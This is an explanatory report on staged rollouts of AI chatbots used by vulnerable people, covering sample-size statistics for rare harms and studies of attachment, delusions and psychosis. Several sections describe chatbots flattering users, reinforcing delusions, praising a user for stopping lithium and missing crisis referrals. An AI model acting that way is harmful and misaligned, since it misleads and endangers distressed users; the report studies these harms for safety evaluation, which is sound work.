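# Staged rollout of AI chatbots used by vulnerable people

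## What a staged rollout is and who counts as vulnerable

A staged rollout releases a product to successively larger or more vulnerable groups of people, with a decision after each stage to continue or stop. Drug companies bring new medicines to patients this way, and software companies use a faster version for updates. Staging is awkward for AI chatbots because many people turn to them in distress and their makers change them often. People use chatbots for emotional support, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, had authorised none for mental health care as of November 2026, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a note from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress.

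A staged rollout has three parts. The company limits exposure, meaning who uses the product, which version they have, how much they use it and for how long. It measures what happens to those people. Then someone decides whether to increase exposure.

A release can look staged without that last part. Suppose a company gives a new, warmer version of its chatbot to 1 per cent of users on a Monday, 10 per cent on Thursday, half the following Monday and everyone three days later. On the second day, a man tells the new version that he has stopped taking his lithium, and it congratulates him. His sister emails the company to complain, but staff don't open her email until the third week, when every user already has the new version. This was a slow launch that protected nobody, because nothing that happened during those ten days could have changed the dates.

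With the same percentages, a rule could hold exposure at 1 per cent until reviewers have read a set number of conversations about medication and self-harm and a named person has signed off. The reviewers might still miss the lithium exchange, but if they find it, 99 per cent of users will still have the old version.

Real releases can be hard to classify from outside. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) describes how the company expanded advertising in ChatGPT from an early pilot to more than 40 countries. The company tracked "trust, relevance, and overall experience", found that these measures stayed strong, and gave that as its reason to expand. It named no level at which it would have stopped, so an outsider cannot tell whether the expansion depended on the results or would have gone ahead on schedule anyway.

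ChatGPT for Teens shows a different gap. OpenAI announced this set of settings, prompts and filters for users aged 13 to 17 on 18 August 2026 and switched it on gradually. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* compares the chatbot before and after the launch, using the same prompts on the same kinds of test accounts, more than 4,000 prompts in all. Some protections held, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay. Others failed, and some got worse, including crisis referrals. After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the referrals that the testers thought warranted. The Institute, which is partly funded by the AI industry, published the assessment in October. OpenAI may have run its own checks, but the Institute could only ask it to stop marketing the product to teenagers.

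### Four traditions

Clinical trials test a new drug in phases. A company typically gives the drug first to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, then to a few hundred patients, and then to a larger group, comparing it with a placebo or an existing treatment. The phases are meant to catch drugs that are toxic at ordinary doses or do not work.

Drug safety surveillance starts once a drug is on sale. It relies on doctors, patients and manufacturers to report suspected side effects, and aims to catch harms that are too rare or too slow to appear in a trial. Many countries set it up after thalidomide, a sedative that women took during pregnancy, left thousands of babies with malformed limbs around 1960.

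Medical device regulation covers some mental health software as well as scanners and pacemakers. Whether software is covered depends largely on its intended use, meaning what the maker says it is for. Regulators generally ask for more evidence when a failure could do more harm, to catch unsafe or ineffective devices before anyone relies on them.

In a canary release, software engineers give a change to a small share of users, compare those users with the rest, and return them to the previous version (a rollback) if something breaks. Engineers designed the method to catch crashes, errors and slowdowns, most of which appear within minutes or hours.

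### Two senses of vulnerability

A vulnerable user is someone who is more likely than most people to be harmed by a product because of age, illness, dependence or a temporary crisis. The risk depends as much on the product as on the person. Daniel Barron, a contributor to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, argues for judging each task separately. He considers an AI tool that schedules appointments low-risk for most age groups, but says one that helps diagnose people with serious mental illness would almost certainly need heavy human supervision.

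In one sense, being vulnerable means belonging to a group such as children, older people with dementia, or people with psychosis, who lose touch with reality through hallucinations or delusions. Arthur Kleinman, a psychiatrist who contributed to the same publication, would restrict the use of AI as a mental health tool among people with psychotic disorders or at risk of suicide, and would also count the young and the elderly as vulnerable. Membership changes slowly, and in principle somebody can check it against a birth certificate or a medical record.

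OpenAI estimates a user's age from clues such as when they are active, what they talk about and the age they give. The Youth AI Safety Institute's testers registered accounts as adults, then told ChatGPT they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this, but the accounts never switched to the teen version over many days of testing.

The other sense is a temporary state, which can put people in danger even if they belong to no vulnerable group. A woman whose husband died last week is in such a state, and so is a student who has not slept for four nights. A company cannot learn this from a sign-up form, and even an honest answer on the first day could be wrong by the thirtieth. People who do belong to a vulnerable group can also be well at a particular time. Holly Dubois, another contributor to the Academy's publication, accepts that people with serious mental illness have periods of impaired judgment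 but calls it a fallacy to assume that anyone with bipolar disorder is always impaired.

Vulnerable states leave detectable signs. Dubois points out that long disruptions of sleep may indicate a coming crisis, and describes Mindstrong, a care service that enrolled more than ten thousand patients between 2020 and 2023. Mindstrong used smartphone sensing alongside contact by text, phone and video. A chatbot company has similar but cruder information, because it knows when each user types.

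A healthy adult who becomes manic is a good test of the definition. Say she is 38, has no psychiatric history, and starts using a chatbot to work on a business idea. In the second week she is writing to it after midnight. By the fourth she is sleeping three hours a night and has put all her savings into the plan. A psychiatrist would recognise this as mania, a period of abnormally high energy and confidence with little need for sleep. The chatbot may have made things worse through sycophancy, its tendency to agree with and flatter users even when doing so misleads them or harms their interests.

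When she signed up, she belonged to no group that anyone would have screened for. By the fourth week she is plainly vulnerable in the second sense, though it would be hard to say exactly when she became so. She may always have had a disposition to bipolar disorder. If so, the definition counts her as vulnerable from the start, because it depends on her actual risk, whether or not anyone knew about it. Or the weeks of use may have helped bring on the mania. In that case her vulnerability is partly a result of using the chatbot, and the company should measure it as an outcome.

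The definition covers both possibilities. A rule that only keeps vulnerable people out at sign-up would have let her in. If the company moves her from the "healthy" group to the "vulnerable" group once she falls ill, the healthy group will look safe whatever the chatbot does. For a fair comparison, she has to stay in the group she was in on the first day.

### General-purpose and purpose-built chatbots

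A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, is sold for any task. A purpose-built chatbot is designed and offered for mental health or wellbeing support. GAO lists education about mental health, breathing exercises and support between therapy sessions among its possible uses. Developers say they train these products on mental health data and therapeutic techniques. According to GAO, both kinds can give wrong answers confidently, and neither has a professional's clinical judgment.

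Wei (2025), a psychiatrist, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that many people use general-purpose chatbots for therapy, companionship and romance, though their makers did not design them primarily for emotional support. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) attributes this demand partly to loneliness and partly to a shortage of care providers and gaps in insurance.

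Some chatbots are hard to classify as purpose-built or not. Stanford's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support* lists products that purport to provide mental health care, including a "Licensed trauma therapist" on character.ai, a service where users talk to invented characters. The persona purports to offer care that character.ai itself was not built to provide. Companion chatbots such as Replika, which people use as a friend or partner, are also hard to classify.

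### Adverse events and caused harm

An adverse event is something bad that happens to a user during or after use, whether or not the product caused it. The term comes from medicine, and it is useful because people can record an event before they agree on its cause.

*We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes three cases. The parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life. A 76-year-old man never came home from a trip to New York to "visit" an AI persona that Meta had developed. A father of three became convinced that he had made a major discovery. All three are adverse events. The first rests on an allegation in a lawsuit. In the second, the persona was the reason for the trip, which is a firmer connection than most, but this doesn't explain what went wrong on the way. The National Academy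 of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* uses cautious wording about causation, saying that chatbots "may have caused" psychosis in a small number of cases.

Comparing users with non-users will not show how chatbots affect people, because people who are already struggling are more likely to ask a chatbot for help. McBain, Cantor and colleagues surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 for *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026). Those who had spoken to a physician about their mental health in the previous six months had 1.89 times the odds of having used a chatbot for mental health advice (95 per cent confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). Users would therefore probably have more crises than non-users even if chatbots had no effect.

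A list of adverse events can also mislead in the other direction, because it leaves out the ones that a chatbot prevented. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences cites a survey in which 3 per cent of young Replika users credited the chatbot with helping to prevent suicidal thoughts. These are self-reports with no comparison group, so they are no better as proof of benefit than the lawsuits are as proof of harm. Congressional Research Service analyst Greene-Sanders (2026) notes that much of what is known about how people interact with these chatbots comes from short-term studies or from the companies.

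### How many people use chatbots for support

Calculating a rate of adverse events requires knowing how many people were exposed. GAO puts this at nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 in 2025, which matches the 19.2 per cent, or about 8.2 million people, found in a survey by McBain and colleagues. Of these, 42.8 per cent, or roughly 3.5 million, sought such advice from chatbots at least monthly. Nine in ten users found the advice somewhat or very helpful, and 63.3 per cent had told nobody about it, so a parent or doctor who sees one of them in a crisis may have no idea that a chatbot was involved.

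The researchers counted advice that young people sought when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, which are common feelings in adolescence. They also did not separate therapy chatbots from multi-use ones, as Advisory Board's *AMA sounds the alarm over youths turning to AI* (2026) points out, so the 8.2 million cannot be divided between the two. The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, found that a lower share of teenagers, 12 per cent, use chatbots for emotional support or advice, according to Silberling's *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (2026). Age probably explains some of the gap, because McBain and colleagues included people up to 21, and those aged 18 to 21 had 3.65 times the odds of use of those aged 12 to 14.

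The estimates for adults range from 6 per cent, in YouGov's *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI exacerbating mental health problems*, to more than half, in a poll for George Mason University reported in OPEN MINDS's *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress*. The Stanford brief, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) and a poll by the health policy organisation KFF (2026) give figures in between.

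| Source | What US adults said they had used AI for | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Therapy | 6% |
| Pew Research Center | Emotional support | 10% |
| KFF | Mental health information or advice, past year | 16% |
| Stanford | Mental health purposes | 24% |
| YouGov | Advice on a personal matter | 25% |
| OPEN MINDS | Managing stress, anxiety or other mental health needs | 53.6% |

Much of this spread seems to come from wording. YouGov's two figures, from the same poll, differ fourfold depending on whether the use is described as "therapy" or "advice on a personal matter". The George Mason figure is harder to accept because it comes from 507 people and is more than five times what Pew found with 5,119 respondents, though the George Mason question, about stress and anxiety, was also broader. Even among adults under 30, Pew found only about one in five using chatbots for emotional support.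 Pew's 10 per cent is the safer estimate for emotional support in the narrow sense, and it amounts to more than 25 million American adults.

None of these polls is global, and most ChatGPT users are outside the United States. OpenAI reported more than 1 billion weekly users at the end of August 2026, and its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion a month later. OpenAI usually counts someone as active if they have sent a message in the past seven days, according to its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* reports, citing OpenAI's own research, that one person with two accounts or devices can count twice. The total is also a poor measure of exposure, because it counts a user who asked for one recipe the same as one who talked until four every morning. Even so, a first stage covering 1 per cent of 1.2 billion users would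 reach about 12 million accounts, more than the number of young Americans who have ever asked any chatbot for mental health advice.

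## Rare harms and how many users a test needs

How many people a test needs depends on how rare the harm is. A pilot with 100 users will almost certainly show that a chatbot upsets one person in five, but it will usually include no cases of a harm that affects one person in a thousand, even if that harm is severe. The pilot therefore gives very little information about harms that rare.

### The rule of three

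Suppose 100 people use a new chatbot for a month and none of them attempts suicide. If each user has probability p of attempting suicide during that month, and one user's outcome does not affect another's, the chance of seeing no attempts is (1 − p)^100. If the true rate is 1 per cent, that chance is 37 per cent, so seeing no attempts would be unsurprising. If the true rate is 3 per cent, the chance is about 5 per cent. Statisticians conventionally use 5 per cent as the cutoff, so they would treat rates above about 3 per cent as ruled out with 95 per cent confidence.

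If none of n users is harmed, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harm, p, is the value at which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and the upper limit is about 3/n. This is the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons for groups of more than 30 patients. Some surgeons were claiming zero deaths in their series of keyhole operations.

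If no cases of a harm appear among 100 users, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. With 30,000 users and no cases, the upper limit falls to 1 in 10,000, which could still mean up to 100,000 people harmed on a service with a billion users. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one case of a harm that affects one user in a million, a company needs about 3 million users.

One way people misuse the limit is to treat three as a reasonable ceiling on the number of future events. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) object to this in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*. If the true rate is right at the limit, a second test of the same size will produce three events on average, and more than three about a third of the time.

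The limit is also a poor estimate of the actual rate. Multiplying 3 per cent by a billion users gives 30 million suicide attempts a month, and a pilot with no attempts is not a good reason to plan for that many. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that deliberately cautious figures can lead to poor decisions when people use them later. They would start from what is already known, which for a chatbot might be the rate among users of the previous version, and adjust it using the test results.

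### OpenAI's estimates of distress

The most widely used figures on how many chatbot users are in serious distress come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted its percentages into numbers of people, using the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
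|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show more than one sign. In the suicide row, the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

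To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to each kind of sensitive conversation, asked outside clinicians to review its definitions, and measured how often such conversations appeared in live traffic. Its detection system flags some harmless conversations and misses some worrying ones. OpenAI called the results an initial analysis and warned that small differences in measurement can change the numbers considerably because these conversations are so rare.

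If a pilot's users resembled ChatGPT's, a group of 100 would have about a 7 per cent chance of including anyone with signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Most such pilots would therefore end the week with no evidence of how the chatbot responds to such a person.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have updated the percentages. *An update on our mental health-related work* (OpenAI, February 2026) contains no new ones, and *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, May 2026) calls high-risk cases rare without giving a number. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (November 2026), a study of people who turn to chatbots while suicidal or otherwise seriously unwell, still relied on the 0.15 per cent figure. Applied to a billion weekly users, the old shares would mean 700,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.5 million with signs of suicidal planning. These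 are rough guesses because they assume the shares haven't changed in a year in which OpenAI replaced its default model and gained at least 200 million weekly users.

Newer figures from elsewhere count conversations instead of people. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran an automatic classifier over 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection. The classifier identified a real person asking for help with a psychological problem in 0.21 per cent of them and any mention of mental health in 4.90 per cent, a 23-fold difference due to the definition alone.

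*Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, found signs of severe user vulnerability in about one conversation in 300. It found a severe potential for the chatbot to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076 per cent of conversations, and evidence that a distortion had occurred in 0.048 per cent. The last figure comes closest to measuring harm, though it is still based on what people typed.

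### Distress among users and harm caused by the chatbot

OpenAI's 0.15 per cent includes people who were suicidal before they opened ChatGPT, people the chatbot made worse, and people it talked out of an attempt. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed.

OpenAI's figure would be easier to interpret alongside a base rate, meaning how often the same thing happens without the chatbot, but the available base rates measure something else. Platformer cites a finding that 12.6 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. That finding covers a whole year, one country and one age group, while OpenAI counted explicit signs in a single week among users of all ages worldwide. The gap between the two figures doesn't show that ChatGPT users are unusually safe, because most people with suicidal thoughts may not mention them to a chatbot in any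 given week.

The estimate also leaves out people who came to harm but typed nothing the system would flag. For example, a man who stops taking his lithium because a chatbot praised the idea may never mention suicide or show obvious signs of mania in a conversation.

OpenAI's measurements of ChatGPT's replies come closer to showing what the chatbot itself contributes. OpenAI tested the default model on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, and the share of replies that met its standards rose from 27 per cent to 92 per cent after an update. Because testers prepare these cases in advance, they don't have to wait for rare crises to occur among users. But OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) cautions that error rates on such tests do not represent average traffic, and neither the addendum nor the report of the test results covers what happened to any user. The rule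 of three also applies here, so a model that passed all 1,000 cases could still fail up to 3 in 1,000 similar ones.

Reports of harm describe outcomes but not how many people were exposed. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts that people had sent to a support group, the Human Line Project, about themselves or someone close to them. Clinicians judged that 102 of the accounts described delusions, and four accounts described deaths by suicide. The chatbot was ChatGPT in 126 of the 185 accounts.

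The 126 accounts can't be used to estimate how common the harm is. Dividing 126 by the 900 million people who were using ChatGPT each week in February 2026 gives about one in 7 million, but the 126 depends on how many people had heard of a website run by a support group, and nobody knows how many harmed users that leaves out. Nobody verified the accounts or established that the chatbot was the cause. Morrin and colleagues fairly describe their findings as preliminary signal detection, meaning that the evidence justifies an investigation but is not proof.

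### Comparing two versions

A company can test whether a new version causes harm by assigning users to the old or new version at random. People who were already ill will then fall into both groups in roughly equal numbers, so a large enough difference between the groups must come from the new version. The company also has to measure both groups at the same time and with the same definition. Otherwise, a change in definition like the one McBain and colleagues examined would hide any real effect.

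How large the groups must be depends on chance variation. Call the rate in the old group p₁, the rate in the new group p₂, and the number of users in each group n. The observed difference will vary from one test to the next with a standard deviation, or typical size of error, of

√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n].

Researchers usually accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, so the observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard deviations before they call it real. They also usually want 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of the size they care about. That requires the true difference to be another 0.84 standard deviations beyond the threshold, or 2.80 in total. Setting p₂ − p₁ equal to 2.80 standard deviations and solving for n gives

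n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)².

If a new version raises the share of weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania by a tenth, from 0.07 to 0.077 per cent, the formula gives about 2.35 million users in each group. Over a week, the company should expect to flag about 1,650 users on the old version and 1,810 on the new one. The difference of about 165 is 2.8 times the typical error of 59.

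Suppose an event happens to one in a million users during the test, and the new version doubles that rate. Each group needs about 23.5 million users to detect the increase, and the company would be comparing roughly 24 events with 47. The table gives the numbers for other base rates.

| Base rate during the test | Users per group to detect a 10% rise | Users per group to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
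| 0.15% | 1.1 million | 15,700 |
| 0.07% | 2.35 million | 33,600 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 165 million | 2.35 million |
| 1 in a million | 1.65 billion | 23.5 million |

These figures assume that the groups are of equal size and that the company looks at the results only once, at the end, since repeated checks raise the risk of a false alarm. If the company instead gives the new version to 1 per cent of its users and compares them with the other 99 per cent, it can estimate the old version's rate almost exactly. Detecting a doubling of a one-in-a-million event then takes about 12 million users on the new version, roughly half as many as with equal groups.

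A longer test also needs fewer users. If the event happens to one user in a million each week, it happens to ten in a million over ten weeks, and groups of 2.35 million are enough to detect a doubling. However, the company must leave both versions unchanged for those ten weeks while some users stay on the more harmful one.

### What a large service could see

One per cent of a billion users is 10 million people. A test that splits them into two groups of 5 million is more than large enough to detect a 10 per cent rise in signs of psychosis, suicidal planning or heightened attachment within a week. A test on a purpose-built chatbot with 20,000 users could not detect rises that small, and could not reliably detect even a doubling in signs of psychosis or mania within a week.

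A change in the flagged share would still not show by itself whether the new version helped or harmed users. A warmer version might lead more people to mention suicidal thoughts they already had, which would raise the share although nobody was worse off. The share might also fall because a colder version drove people in distress to a rival chatbot.

Having many users also doesn't help a company detect a harm it isn't measuring. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI did not see the scale of the disturbing conversations because its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

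A test group of 10 million people is too small to detect a doubling of a one-in-a-million event. An equal comparison would need more than 20 million people in each group, and even a comparison with all other users would need slightly more than 10 million in the test group. Detecting a 10 per cent rise in such an event would take 1.65 billion people in each group, more than ChatGPT's entire weekly audience, so no trial design in the table would find it. On a service with a billion users, that rise would mean about 100 extra cases over the period of the test.

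Some harms are easier to recognise because they are otherwise very rare. The 76-year-old man who never came home from his trip to New York had set out to visit a chatbot character, which very few people do. If a new version caused one such trip per million users, a first stage of 10 million users would produce about ten, and two or three might be enough to raise the alarm. The company would not need a comparison group to notice the problem, but it would need someone to report the cases.

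Most of the outcomes that matter also happen away from the chatbot. Social isolation appeared in 57 per cent of the accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed, a relationship breakdown in 33 per cent and job loss in 17 per cent. A user who has died and one who has switched to another product look identical in the company's records, because both have stopped using the chatbot. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) acknowledges that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or what people did afterwards, and suggests interviewing users later to find out.

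Missing outcomes make a test less able to detect rare harms. If a company learns of only one event in ten, a test with 30,000 users and no reported events rules out rates above 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. Detecting a doubling of a one-in-a-million event then takes 235 million users in each group instead of 23.5 million.

Interviews would recover some of the missing events, but probably not the worst ones. In accounts sent to the Human Line Project, the share reporting a loss of insight, where the person no longer recognised that something was wrong, was 38 percentage points higher among relatives and friends than among users. Relatives may have been describing more severe cases, but a person having a delusion is also unlikely to report it as one. A company that interviews only its users will tend to miss these people, along with anyone in hospital or dead.

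## Harms that build up over time or reach many people at once

A bigger test finds rarer harms, but tests also miss harms for other reasons. If a chatbot slowly made a third of its users lonelier over a year, a one-week test on ten million people would probably not show it, while a one-year test on a few hundred probably would. Most such harms can be found without a large number of users, so a company that believes the common claim that they appear "only at scale" may wait for general release to learn something it could have learned earlier.

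| Why a test misses the harm | Example | What would reveal it | Only at scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It needs long use | Emotional reliance, delusions that strengthen over weeks | Following the same people for months | No |
| The test excluded the people affected | Worsening psychosis | A different sample | No |
| It needs several features together | Memory combined with an agreeable tone | Testing the features together | Rarely |
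| One model serves everyone | A bad update that reaches all users in a week | A test shows the fault, but not the effect of many crises at once | Partly |
| It shows only in a population | Fewer people seeking care | Large numbers, time and outside records, or a comparison of regions | Sometimes |

A harm can fit more than one row. Delusions, for example, develop slowly and are rare, so finding them takes months and many users.

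### Attachment and loneliness

Emotional reliance is an attachment to a chatbot that crowds out relationships, duties or wellbeing. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied how attachment forms. They adjusted an open model to produce versions ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday over four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

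In the first session, people rated the warm versions of the chatbot 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations rose over the month, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. By the end, 23 per cent of participants wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependency. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person developed this pattern. Warmth also increased people's wish for AI companionship after four weeks, but not detectably after one conversation.

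Detecting a difference of 1 in 23 between two versions would take about 1,500 people per group, according to the sample-size formula for such comparisons. OpenAI could recruit that many in minutes, but it would still have to wait the month.

Researchers from MIT and OpenAI ran a trial of similar length on ChatGPT itself. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a way of communicating (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal topics they were given, non-personal topics they were given or topics they chose).

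At equal amounts of use, people in both voice groups ended slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on ChatGPT than people who typed. People assigned personal topics ended slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who could choose any topic. Across all groups, loneliness and time spent with other people both fell a little. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT or the time of year caused these declines.

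Participants who used ChatGPT more tended to be lonelier, socialise less, depend on it more emotionally and use it more compulsively. This is weaker evidence than the comparisons between groups, because participants chose how long to talk (5.3 minutes a day on average, 27.7 at most). Someone whose relationship ended in the second week may have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more for that reason. Fang and colleagues adjusted for loneliness at the start of the month, but this does not account for loneliness that began during the month.

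The trial was also small enough that, even if none of its 981 participants had had a suicidal crisis during the month, the true rate could still have been as high as 3 in 1,000.

A longer study has the same difficulty with cause and effect. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy users at the start tended to still be heavy users at the end, when heavy users had lower wellbeing and spent less time with people in person. But heavy use at the start was not directly linked to wellbeing a year later. The link they found was between use and wellbeing measured in the same survey, so unhappiness could have led to the use. The study also lost nearly two-thirds of its original participants.

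Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, assigned at random. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, and the gap was 0.16 two weeks after the experiment ended. People who had held an account for longer benefited more, while minutes of daily use made no difference to the benefit. This is consistent with a harm that builds up slowly, and it suggests that daily minutes are a poor measure of exposure.

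This result should be read with some caution. About 26 per cent of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14 per cent of the 14-day group, although correcting for this gave similar estimates. Giving up AI also had no detectable effect on people's emotional state.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports another trial, in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days, with no overall difference in loneliness. The two results are compatible, because a simple comparison of about 90 people per group can reliably detect only effects of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or larger. The effect Zhao and colleagues found was a quarter of that size.

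### The belief feedback loop

Delusions may also build up through repeated use. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, propose a loop between a user's beliefs and a chatbot's agreement. The name comes from a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. The loop runs roughly like this:

1. A user mentions a suspicion, for example that his colleagues left him out of lunch on purpose.
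2. The chatbot treats the suspicion as reasonable. Its training encourages this, because the people who rate a model's answers tend to prefer ones that fit their own views.
3. The user takes the reply as outside confirmation from something knowledgeable and sympathetic, and becomes surer.
4. He states the belief more strongly in his next message, which becomes part of the text from which the chatbot generates its reply.
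5. The chatbot's next reply fits the stronger belief, and the cycle repeats. If he also sees less of other people, fewer of them will contradict him.

Dohnány and colleagues tested the idea with 300 simulated conversations of ten turns, all starting from the missed lunch. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played users with different levels of paranoia, a second played chatbots that ranged from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing, and a third rated each message for paranoia from 1 to 10. A more paranoid chatbot message predicted a more paranoid reply from the user (coefficient 0.374), and the user's effect on the chatbot was slightly larger (0.450).

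The simulation shows that the loop can occur between two copies of a language model. It is weak evidence about people because the same model played the user, the chatbot and the judge, and the researchers had told some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia. The researchers call many aspects of their proposal speculative.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a user who updates beliefs perfectly according to the rules of probability. This user could still spiral into false certainty when talking to a sycophantic chatbot, so in the model the loop does not require a user who reasons badly. Preventing the chatbot from inventing facts did not remove the effect, because a chatbot can mislead someone with true statements if it picks only the ones that favour his view. Warning the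 user about sycophancy did not remove the effect either.

The best test of chatbot sycophancy on people over several weeks gives little support to the third step. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to discuss personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot for three weeks, or to use none. People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt no more certain of their views than people who used the neutral one. But they became less satisfied with their real-life social contact (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale) and nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to friends and family.

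This suggests that agreement alone is not enough to make most people surer of everyday opinions. It doesn't rule out the loop, because the participants were discussing careers and habits rather than secret plots, and the researchers reset the chatbot's history after each conversation, so a belief could not build up in it from one day to the next.

### Judging whole conversations

If harm builds up this way, a reviewer reading replies one at a time could approve every one and still miss it. "That sounds hurtful" and "you know your colleagues better than I do" are both decent answers to the man who missed lunch, but after two hundred such answers he may be certain of a conspiracy.

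Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) argue in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that testers should judge how a conversation develops from turn to turn. Most current tests score a single reply or about five turns. The 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI had sent ChatGPT more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts.

A chatbot's behaviour can also change as a conversation gets longer. Morrin and colleagues cite a 40-turn test by OpenAI on suicide and self-harm, in which the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer acceptable replies as the conversation went on. The October version was steadier. A one-turn test would have missed much of that difference.

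An average score can hide harm that builds up over a conversation. Two chatbots that each give 4 bad replies out of 40 both score 90 per cent. But one might make scattered mistakes and correct them, while the other gives 36 good replies and then endorses a delusion four times in a row. Morrin and colleagues propose that testers report when the first dangerous reply appears, whether the chatbot recovers when challenged, and whether it keeps offering help.

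They also argue that a transcript is a poor guide to someone's state of mind, since two people can type similar words while one is calm and the other is close to a crisis. Researchers should ask users after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider contrary evidence and how strongly they want to continue. They should then find out how the users slept. This is slower and more expensive than scoring text. Single-reply tests remain useful for acute dangers, such as instructions for suicide, where one answer can be enough to cause harm.

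### Whether chatbots cause delusions or worsen them

The evidence on actual delusions comes mainly from hospital records and individual cases. No trial has randomly assigned at-risk people to an agreeable or a neutral chatbot and counted how many developed psychosis.

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 people (0.013 per cent) whose chatbot use appeared to have worsened psychosis. They judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases, become the subject of the delusion in 6, and set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in 3.

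These numbers suggest that chatbots worsen psychosis more often than they cause it, but they don't prove that chatbots do either. The raters put a patient in this group only if they judged that chatbot use had worsened the psychosis, so the count assumes this effect and can't be used to prove it. Bergson and colleagues also note that 24 of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The release came about 17 months into a 40-month search, and many more people used chatbots afterwards, so most cases would have fallen in the later period even if every model were equally risky.

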